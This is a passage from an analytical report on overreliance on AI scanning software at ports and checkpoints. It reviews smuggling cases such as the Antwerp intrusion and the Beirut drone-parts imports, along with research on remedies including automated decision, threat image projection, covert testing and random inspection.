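If the software stopped raising correct alarms but kept raising false ones, the port would have trouble noticing. The total would fall from about 509 to 500 alarms per 10,000 loads, and chance alone commonly moves it by 20 or more. Staff would soon become suspicious if the alarms stopped altogether, since working software would leave 60 loads in a row unflagged less than 5% of the time.

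Officers would not discover the fault through experience either. All ten contraband loads would now go unflagged, so about 1 unflagged load in 950 would contain contraband, up from 1 in 9,500. An officer who trusted every "clear" would still be right 99.9% of the time.

Opening 3% of unflagged loads at random would eventually expose the problem. If staff accepted the software's verdict without reading the images, these checks would find contraband about once in every 33,000 loads scanned, compared with once in every 330,000 when the software worked. By the first find, about 33 contraband loads would typically have arrived, and nearly all of them would have got through. Known test loads could reveal the fault sooner, provided it affected them in the same way as real contraband.

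The careful officer's 80% also depends on the image being sound. If the fault or tampering affects the image, the officer and the software both work from false evidence, and reading every scan offers much less protection. The port then needs checks that do not depend on the scanner, such as dogs, weighing and physical searches. If officers use these only after an alarm or a suspicious image, they will not use them on loads the scanner has wrongly cleared.

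## Reported smuggling cases

Unlike security assessments, which list what an adversary could do to a scanner, court cases and investigations show what smugglers have done. Contraband can get past a scanner in several ways. Smugglers may cause the scanner or its software to produce a wrong image or verdict. They may bypass the scanner by moving the load before anyone scans it or by paying someone to let it through. A checkpoint may have too few people to read its images. Or the scanner and the officer may both identify the goods correctly but not recognise them as dangerous. Most published cases involve bypassing the scanner, usually with an employee's help.

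### The intrusion at Antwerp

In 2020 and 2021, a hacker working with drug traffickers had a way into the systems that manage containers, gates and staff access at a container terminal in Antwerp. He had persuaded an employee to install malicious software on a work computer, where it stayed active for months, according to The Record's *Dutch court sentences hacker who used port systems to smuggle cocaine*. He boasted in messages to clients of having "total control", but investigators found repeated attempts to gain administrator rights, so he may have had less control than he claimed.

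A Dutch court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2022. In January 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reduced this to seven, partly because the appeal had taken too long. He has appealed again. The court also found him guilty of attempted extortion and of helping organise a shipment of 210 kilograms of cocaine, which Dutch authorities had intercepted in Rotterdam in September 2020.

He is not known to have accessed any scanners. He had little reason to tamper with one, since traffickers who can get a container out of the terminal before customs inspects it don't need to change its scan image.

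In *Inside Job*, by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, an expert says the attack was "noisy" and would have set off plenty of alerts if the port's systems had been set up to detect it. The absence of alerts therefore did not show that the terminal was safe.

### Corrupt officers and port workers

The hacker depended on an employee, as do many other traffickers. The World Customs Organization's *Infiltration of maritime cargo supply chains* (2025) analyses more than 2,600 drug seizures from 2023 and 2024. It concludes that people working in the maritime supply chain had some involvement in the smuggling in about 68% of cases, and that these cases accounted for 41% of the drugs by weight.

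The analysts inferred some of the insider involvement from how the drugs travelled, so the result is not a count of convicted insiders. Much of the data comes from public reports, and Europe is better covered than North America. The analysis also leaves out undetected drugs, which may include the shipments with the best inside help.

Several insiders received prison sentences in 2026. A former US border officer in San Diego was sentenced to nine years in August for taking bribes to let vehicles carrying drugs through inspection lanes, according to KESQ's *Ex-San Diego CBP officer sentenced to 9 years* (2026). He had passed on his working hours and lane assignments. Where a separate command centre reads the scans, as at some newer US crossings, a corrupt officer at the booth might also have to ignore a referral from colleagues, which is riskier than waving through a car that nobody has examined.

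Corrupt senior officials can do more damage than a corrupt officer in one lane. CNN Indonesia's *Kasus Suap Impor, Eks Direktur Bea Cukai Rizal Divonis 9 Tahun Penjara* (2026) reported that three former Indonesian customs officials, one of them a director, received prison sentences of nine, seven and six years in November over bribes connected with imports of counterfeit goods.

Private companies employ many of the people who handle freight. A supervisor at a UPS depot in Essex used his position to get cocaine from the Netherlands through undetected, according to The News International's *UPS worker jailed for 12 years after smuggling £10m of cocaine* (2026). The operation brought in 290 kilograms over five weeks in April and May 2020. At the port of Antwerp, a security officer diverted cameras in June 2020 to help traffickers bring in 455 kilograms. A court first acquitted him, but the Antwerp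 Court of Appeal sentenced him to four years in prison, according to The Brussels Times' *Security officer goes from acquittal to four years in prison*.

No one is known to have altered an image or fooled detection software in any of these cases. A better detector would have helped only if the load had gone through it and an honest person had acted on the result.

Detection software could also make corruption harder to recognise. An officer who takes a bribe to release an unflagged load leaves the same record as one who trusted the software too much, and both can point to the lack of an alarm. If an agency automates image reading, smugglers may target the people who choose which loads to scan or who can cancel alarms.

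### Routes that avoid the scanners

Smugglers can also avoid a well-equipped port altogether. Riehle (2026), in *Europol Report Highlights Shift in Maritime Cocaine Trafficking*, summarises a January 2026 report on this by Europol, the EU's police agency. High cocaine production in Latin America and rising use in Europe sustain a lucrative market and encourage criminal networks to develop new methods. According to Belga News Agency's *Drug gangs turn to drones and submarines to bypass port controls*, these networks have diversified from large shipments through ports such as Antwerp and Rotterdam to other routes and vessels, including unmanned ones.

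This helps explain why the amount of cocaine that officers found in shipping containers in seven European countries fell by 34% between 2023 and 2024, from 311 to 206 tonnes. Yet the World Customs Organization reports that neither the price nor the availability of cocaine in Europe changed that year. Notes de Seguretat's *The white mirage* (2026) reports that prices have since fallen in several Western European countries, which makes a shortage unlikely.

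Officers made 473 finds in 2024, up from 439, but the average find shrank from about 710 kilograms to 436. Traffickers may have been spreading their risk over more ports and more, smaller loads.

Seizures abroad provide a partial check on domestic seizure figures. German authorities found about 20 tonnes of cocaine in containers in 2023 and 14.5 tonnes in 2024. Over the same period, seizures in Latin America from containers bound for Germany rose from about 19 tonnes to 37. Better work by Latin American officers could explain both changes, since cocaine seized there never reaches Germany. But the figures are not evidence that traffickers had lost interest in the German route.

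### Beirut: correct readings and a missed pattern

Of the cases here, only Beirut directly concerns AI scanners, and according to the complaint, the scanners read the images correctly. Chebaklo, a board member of the Beirut Port Authority, describes the case in *What Beirut’s Port Scanners Miss About Militant Supply Chains* (8 June 2026).

According to Chebaklo, the port's new software looks for anomalies in each X-ray image and compares it with the shipping manifest. It raises an alarm if, for example, a container declared as plastic toys seems to hold heavy machinery. Batteries, small propellers and fibre-optic cable arrived in separate containers over several weeks, on different ships and for different companies. Each load matched its paperwork, so the system cleared it. Chebaklo believes that armed groups were using such parts to build attack drones in Lebanon. He blames the people who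 set up the system for not configuring it to compare shipments with one another.

On this account, the scanner interpreted the image correctly but missed the threat. This differs from automation bias in the usual sense, because an officer carefully reading every scan without software would have cleared the same loads. Opening the containers might not have helped either. Alhurra's *Customs Documents Reveal Hezbollah Drone Network* cites a source familiar with Lebanese customs who said that staff did not know the military use of the fibre-optic spools and had no specific instructions to stop them. According to Alhurra, many of the parts probably entered legally.

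Treating a match with the paperwork as proof that a load is harmless would be overreliance. A match is good evidence that the trader declared the goods honestly. That matters a great deal for collecting duties, which was one of the main reasons Lebanon wanted the scanners, but it is not evidence of what the buyer will do with the goods.

#### What the dates and figures support

The dates contradict part of Chebaklo's account. His main evidence is a rise in fibre-optic imports between 2023 and 2024, and he writes that the AI scanners had correctly identified all of those shipments. But Abou Zeid (2025) reported in *Lebanon steps up port security* that the first of the new scanners reached Beirut only in November 2025. Ministers announced the scanners' activation on 30 April 2026, less than six weeks before Chebaklo's article appeared.

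It is also unclear how much AI was in use by then. When the scanners arrived, the finance minister called the image analysis program "upcoming", according to L'Orient Today's *Tripoli, after Beirut Port receives new high-tech scanners to strengthen security*. When they were activated, he still described adopting AI as part of ongoing work, according to LBCI's *Lebanese Ministers highlight port scanner rollout and customs modernization efforts* (2026). However, Naharnet's *US ambassador inspects AI-scanners at Beirut port* calls the scanners themselves AI-powered. The software may have cleared some drone parts in spring 2026, but it cannot have cleared the imports Chebaklo uses to show the pattern.

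The import figures from Alhurra's analysis of customs data are also weak evidence. They show fibre-optic imports rising from 83,000 tons to 146,000. Alhurra says one drone spool weighs 2 kilograms, so the extra 63,000 tons would be enough for more than 31 million spools. Yet Alhurra estimates that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement and political party, brought in hundreds of drones and spools, and 500 spools would weigh one ton.

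Drones can therefore account for only a tiny part of the increase. The total is also suspiciously large, at more than 20 kilograms per person in Lebanon, so the data may contain an error in the units or cover much more than fibre-optic cable. Even if the true figures were in kilograms, the increase would be enough for over 31,000 spools. Chebaklo writes that he checked the port's documents and they confirmed the news reports, but he does not publish his count.

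This also weakens his suggestion that AI should look for unusual surges in imports. A few hundred spools would not stand out from the ordinary variation in such a large category. Investigators would be more likely to find them by tracing the companies and buyers involved, as Chebaklo also proposes.

#### Independent evidence of a supply network

The claim that ordinary-looking companies bought parts for Hezbollah's drones is better supported. Spanish police announced the arrest of three suspects in Spain and one in Germany after discovering that companies owned by Lebanese nationals were trading in large quantities of drone components. According to LBCI, the parts may have been enough for hundreds or even thousands of drones.

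In June 2026, Lebanese authorities arrested a businessman at France's request. A judicial source told Agence France-Presse that he admitted importing electrical equipment and delivering it to someone who might belong to Hezbollah, but denied knowing its purpose (Naharnet, *Lebanon arrests man in Hezbollah drone case*, 2026). The arrest does not prove his guilt, and neither case shows that parts went through Beirut's new scanners. Hezbollah had been using fibre-optic drones since early March, before the scanners were active, so at least some of the parts must have arrived without being scanned by them.

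#### Software or people?

Chebaklo himself raises the objection that better software makes little difference if the people who receive its alarms are working for the smugglers. An unnamed Western security source alleged that Hezbollah had "reasserted its control" over the port to bring in weapons from Iran, according to Long War Journal's *Iran reportedly smuggling weapons to Hezbollah via Beirut port* (2025). Before the new scanners arrived, LBCI reported an allegation that people had deliberately delayed repairs to the old ones to obstruct inspections. If either allegation is true, Beirut's older problem was people bypassing inspections.

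Chebaklo replies that this has become much harder. Customs operates the new scanners, but the port authority can watch them at all times, so smugglers would need agents in several control rooms at once. He concedes that Hezbollah may have active members in customs. He also cites the group's growing use of tunnels, illegal crossings and small harbours as evidence that the scanners are working.

As a board member, he has an interest in presenting the port as secure, and outsiders can't check what he sees there. Shared monitoring is still a sensible protection against someone who suppresses an alarm, but it would not have stopped the drone parts, because every control room would have received the same correct match.

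### Has anyone defeated AI image analysis?

No known public case shows smugglers defeating AI image analysis at a working port or border post. No known case from 2025 or 2026 establishes that an officer misread or ignored a freight scan, or that someone altered one. Auditors have reported staff shortages, but the shortages don't come up in any of these cases, perhaps because a criminal court has little reason to ask how busy the staff reading the scans were.

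As with tampering, the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that the software is secure. An agency that discovers how smugglers succeeded has good reason not to publish the method. Suppose smugglers had defeated the software 20 times, and each success had a 2% chance of becoming public. The chance that none had become public would be 0.98^20, or about 67%. Someone who initially thought 20 successes and no successes equally likely should therefore raise the probability of no successes only from 50% to 60%.

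Cases also take years to reach the public. The UPS supervisor received his sentence six years after the smuggling, and the Antwerp hacker received his first sentence a year or more after his intrusion. The Lithuanian and American software is so new that any case involving it may not have reached court yet. This argument is weaker for China, where customs began working on such software much earlier.

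Some of the best evidence about smugglers' methods comes from encrypted phone networks that police penetrated. Investigators in the Antwerp case relied heavily on messages from one network, Sky ECC, and the UPS supervisor used another, EncroChat. Sky ECC messages could reveal a great deal about bribery and stolen access, but little about how smugglers respond to AI, because authorities dismantled the network in early 2021, before most customs services had software that reads scans.

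Smugglers have had other ways to move their goods, which is a better reason than the lack of reported cases to doubt that they often defeat the software. A trafficker who can pay a port worker or use a quieter harbour has little need to learn how a detection model works. That could change if agencies scan more loads and make bribery harder, because deceiving the software would then be worth more effort.

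## Trials of remedies

Almost no remedies for overreliance have been tested at ports. Most of the evidence comes from airports, and some from medicine. Airport staff can search a suspicious bag in minutes, but searching a full container can take hours, so a remedy that is practical at a checkpoint may be too slow for freight.

### Automated decision

Officers who can dismiss alarms dismiss many correct ones. Automated decision prevents this by sending every flagged load for further examination. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) compared automated decision with reading X-ray images unaided and with using an explosives aid whose alarms screeners could dismiss. They ran two experiments with screeners from two international airports.

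Automated decision produced the best detection but slightly raised the false alarm rate, to a level that Hättenschwiler and colleagues consider acceptable at a checkpoint. Experienced screeners benefited from the aid only on the harder of two kinds of explosive target, while those with less than a year in the job benefited on both. The two airports' screeners were also not equally familiar with such aids, so experience may not fully explain the difference.

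The 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues gives an idea of how large the benefit could be. Each screener saw 16 bombs, 12 of them marked by the aid, and 34 false alarms. The table compares what screeners did with what would have happened if every alarm had led to a search that found any bomb present:

| | Easier images | Harder images |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs found when screeners could dismiss alarms | 8.6 of 16 | 6.2 of 16 |
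| Bombs found under automated decision | 13.6 of 16 | 12.7 of 16 |
| False alarms searched when screeners could dismiss them | 4 of 34 | 3 of 34 |
| False alarms searched under automated decision | 34 of 34 | 34 of 34 |

Automated decisions would have caused five or six needless searches for each additional bomb found, compared with about 260 at the invented port, where threats are much rarer.

Airports can handle false alarms if they are rare enough. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018) describes a computer simulation of a checkpoint under 192 combinations of conditions, including different false alarm rates and search times. It covered 38,400 hours of screening, which would have taken about six years at a real checkpoint. According to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), such simulations suggest that an airport can search 5% of bags without hiring more staff, but that searching 20% is impractical.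 No comparable limit is known for freight. With a 5% false alarm rate and 1,000 scans a day, Lithuanian inspectors would face about 50 false alarms daily.

An agency that can't afford this may set the software to raise fewer alarms. In the 2020 experiment, the version of the aid with fewer false alarms also found far fewer explosives. Officers would stop ignoring correct alarms, but the software would raise fewer correct alarms. Still, an auditor can check a setting more easily than thousands of hurried decisions by officers.

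Automated decision does not catch threats that the software misses. Huegli and colleagues therefore recommend that screeners send every flagged bag for search but still read all the images, including those without an alarm. Searching flagged bags also reduces the harm from miscues, since someone who searches the whole bag may find a knife that the screener overlooked. In freight, an inspector who opened only the marked part of a load would lose that protection.

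An agency could instead instruct officers to send every flagged load for further inspection. CASRA recommends this where fewer than half of alarms are correct. The instruction requires no change to the equipment, but officers under pressure to keep traffic moving can ignore it.

### Alarm-only viewing

Suppliers promote alarm-only viewing mainly as a way to save work. Smiths Detection's product page *APIDS* lists benefits including fewer images to view, a lower workload where staff are short, and higher throughput.

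No known published trial has measured how many threats get through under alarm-only viewing at a working checkpoint. Canada may run one. CATSA, the country's airport screening authority, wrote in *Beyond the Checkpoint* (2026) that it was testing the method at its own facility in June 2026 and working with the transport ministry to start a trial at an airport. It had also been collecting data at Toronto Pearson since December 2025 on the detection and false alarm rates of similar software on a different type of scanner.

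CATSA expects the method to improve detection by focusing officers' attention on riskier images. This is plausible, because people report threats more readily when they see them more often. But at the invented port, officers would have to confirm 89% of correct alarms, instead of 80%, to find as much contraband as an officer working without software. Even if they confirmed every correct alarm, they would find only the 90% of contraband that the software flags.

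A trial would need to include threats that the software misses. If it measured only how officers handled flagged images, its results could look excellent even if officers missed every threat the software failed to flag.

### Threat image projection

Threat image projection, which inserts stored images of threats into real scans, gives screeners practice at finding things they would otherwise almost never see. It also lets their employer count the threats they miss. Airports that use it typically add a threat to 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener checks the scan again without the inserted image. Rates this low may not fully offset screeners' tendency to miss threats because they are rare.

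Threat image projection works best if screeners can't tell a test from a real threat. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from one European airport. About 34% had a visible flaw, such as one object appearing to pass through another, or depicted an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying in plain view. The rate was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for those added to bags.

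These ratings may exaggerate how often screeners at work recognise a test, because the participants had received an hour's introduction to the possible flaws and could display a frame around the inserted threat. When asked generally whether an image looked artificial, they said yes for only 14% of images.

In the bag images, flaws were less common where there was more overlap and clutter. That is encouraging for mixed freight, although nobody is known to have repeated the study with containers.

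*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on whether the scores measure real detection. The study covers nearly 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compares the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to take real prohibited items through security.

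Screeners with higher projection scores did better in the covert tests. Screeners found 79% of the covert items on average, and those with projection scores one standard deviation above average found about 85%. But screeners found a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, so one who scores 90% on projected images will probably find fewer than 90% of real threats. An earlier study by other researchers found a moderate correlation in one data set and none in another.

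Employers also need enough results to judge a person fairly. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected threats per screener were enough for a rough comparison. Decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, required about 210 on average. By the last six months, average scores had risen above 90%, which made good screeners hard to distinguish, and the number required had reached 324. Fewer than one screener in five had seen that many. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the stored images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

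The machines in this study had no automated explosives detection, so the scores measure how well screeners read images unaided. They can't show whether screeners would do as well on threats that an aid had failed to mark.

### Testing officers on what the software misses

A customs service could use threat image projection to measure overreliance directly. It would insert images of contraband into scans for which the software had raised no alarm, and record whether officers found it. Other officers would see the same scans with the software's results hidden. If officers found 70% of the contraband without the results and 40% with them, the difference of 30 percentage points would be due to the software's influence, not the difficulty of the images. No customs service is known to have published such a test.

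The most useful images would come from loads that the software cleared but in which inspectors found contraband by other means. These images would also reveal the software's weaknesses, so the service would have to protect them carefully.

An officer who read 200 images a shift, with contraband inserted into 1% of them, would see 100 test images in 50 shifts. A service could compare whole teams much sooner. But the tests would change how carefully officers check images, which is what they are meant to measure, because an officer who finds something in 1% of unflagged images has good reason to keep looking. That effect is a reason to run the tests permanently. It also means that a short trial might make an office seem more careful than it would be once the tests stopped.

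The method doesn't work with alarm-only viewing, because officers see only flagged images and would know at once that an unflagged one was a test.

### Covert tests

Covert tests use real objects, so they can reveal failures that projected images cannot, including failures of the scanner, the software and the people who search the load. Buser and colleagues argue that airports need both methods. Screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is harmless once the system indicates that no test image is present.

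Detection rates depend heavily on the test used. In Buser and colleagues' data, the odds of finding the item in the most complex tests were about an eighth of those in the simplest. A service could therefore improve its published detection rate by setting easier tests. To measure overreliance, the service would have to include items its software is known to miss and record whether the software raised an alarm.

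Cost limits the number of covert tests a service can run. A tester can carry a bag through a checkpoint in minutes, but a freight test needs a vehicle, cargo and plausible documents. A service would need about 200 tests under each arrangement to distinguish reliably between hit rates of 80% and 90%. It can run that many much more cheaply with projected images, then use a smaller set of covert tests to check whether the results hold for real loads.

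### Reading the image first

If officers record a decision before they see the software's result, the result cannot influence that decision. But changing the order alone may achieve little, since it made hardly any difference in Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley's baggage experiment.

Keeping the two judgments separate and sending disagreements to a second person looks more promising, although the best evidence, from Berger and colleagues, comes from medicine and other fields outside port and freight security.

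In airport data from Huang and colleagues, inspectors and a model separately judged the same 33,819 images and disagreed on 6,397 of them. If a second inspector had settled each disagreement, that inspector would have read 19% of the images. If second inspectors had performed as well on these images as the first inspectors did overall, the hit rate would have risen from 90% to about 99%, and the false alarm rate would have fallen from 4.9% to 2.9%.

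This estimate is optimistic, because disputed images are probably harder than average. If the second inspectors had found only half the contraband in them, the hit rate would have been 93%. Neither estimate counts contraband that both the inspector and the model missed, which a second reading of disputed images can't recover.

Independent reading loses most of the time the software could save, because a person still has to study every image. A busy post could use it only for a random sample of loads, which would also give the service a continuing record of how well its officers read images without help. Officers could still rush the first reading if they expected the software to catch their mistakes, so the service would have to score that reading separately.

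### Opening cleared loads at random

Random physical examination is the most direct way to find contraband that both the officer and the software missed. Airports already do something similar. Buser and colleagues note that national security rules may include a fixed percentage of hand searches. At a Swiss checkpoint that CASRA modelled, devices randomly select items for explosives testing. The simulations of such checks examined queues and processing times but did not examine how many threats the checks found.

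No customs service is known to have published the results of randomly opening freight that its software had cleared. At Lithuania's 2025 traffic level, examining 3% of scanned loads would mean about 15 checks a day, or 30 team-hours if each check took a team two hours. If a year of these checks found nothing, the service could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,800 such loads contained contraband.

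Inspectors could make the checks cheaper by using dogs or handheld devices first. But if they opened only the loads to which the dogs or devices alerted, the results would leave out anything those methods missed. Inspectors may also search less thoroughly if they know that a load was cleared. A service could mix randomly selected loads with flagged ones and not tell inspectors which are which.

### Training on the software's errors

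Miscues still caused screeners to miss knives in the 2025 experiment, despite general warnings and practice. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2025) recommends a more specific instruction to inspect the whole image after every alarm. Huegli and colleagues leave open whether specific training would reduce the problem.

A fixed procedure for checking alarms may help. Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018), in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*, evaluated one for checked luggage and concluded that it could further improve detection with 3D images. Officers have less to examine this way in flat freight scans.

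Few experiments have tested freight scanning with a detection aid, but the EU-funded ACXIS project ran one. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2017) describes the project's test of 46 Dutch and 21 Swiss customs employees, who read cargo images in which a quarter of the loads contained cigarettes, weapons or imitation drugs. One group trained without an aid for two 15-minute sessions a week over four months. A second group used an aid in both training and tests, and a third had neither training nor an aid. Experts set the alarms by hand because the software was still under development. The aid was meant to find 75% of the contraband and raise false alarms on 25% of harmless loads.

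Training and the aid each improved detection without causing more false alarms. The group with the aid had about the same advantage before and after training, so four months of practice made people better at reading images but not noticeably better at using the aid. The training did not specifically teach them about the aid's errors, so such lessons might still work.

Another aid in the same experiment checked only one part of the container for anomalies. People who used it found more contraband there but missed more elsewhere, perhaps because it drew their attention away. This is direct evidence from customs work that an aid can improve one kind of detection at the expense of another. The participants found contraband far more often than officers do at a port, and the untrained Dutch group were administrative staff, which weakens some of the comparisons.

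Leanne Simpson, who leads training at Smiths Detection, proposes more focused exercises in ASIS International's *Security by Design*. In her example, a trainee receives an image that the AI has flagged with low confidence, and a coach encourages a slower, more systematic search. She reports no trial of this method. An exercise about doubtful alarms also doesn't teach the harder skill of continuing to search when there is no alarm. Trainers could add images in which the software misses something, but too many might lead trainees to distrust software that is usually right.

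### Evidence from outside the image

Intelligence, dogs and other sensors can catch contraband that barely shows in a scan and that a second reading of the same image may miss. No known trial has measured how much these sources reduce overreliance on scanning software. Each also has gaps. Informants know about particular groups, and dogs recognise only the scents they have learned.

Simpson cites an agent of the Israeli airline El Al who stopped a bomb plot at Heathrow Airport in 1986. The X-ray image had not aroused suspicion, but the agent felt something was wrong, questioned the passenger further and found explosives in the bag. The case shows why an agency might want a person's doubts to count even when the scan looks harmless, though a single success can't show how often such suspicions are right.

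Booth officers at American land crossings can already refer a truck whose scan showed no anomaly. They may be less willing to do so just after learning that both the software and the command centre found nothing. An agency could test this by having some booth officers record their own suspicions before they receive the scan result, then comparing how often their referrals lead to contraband with how often other officers' referrals do.
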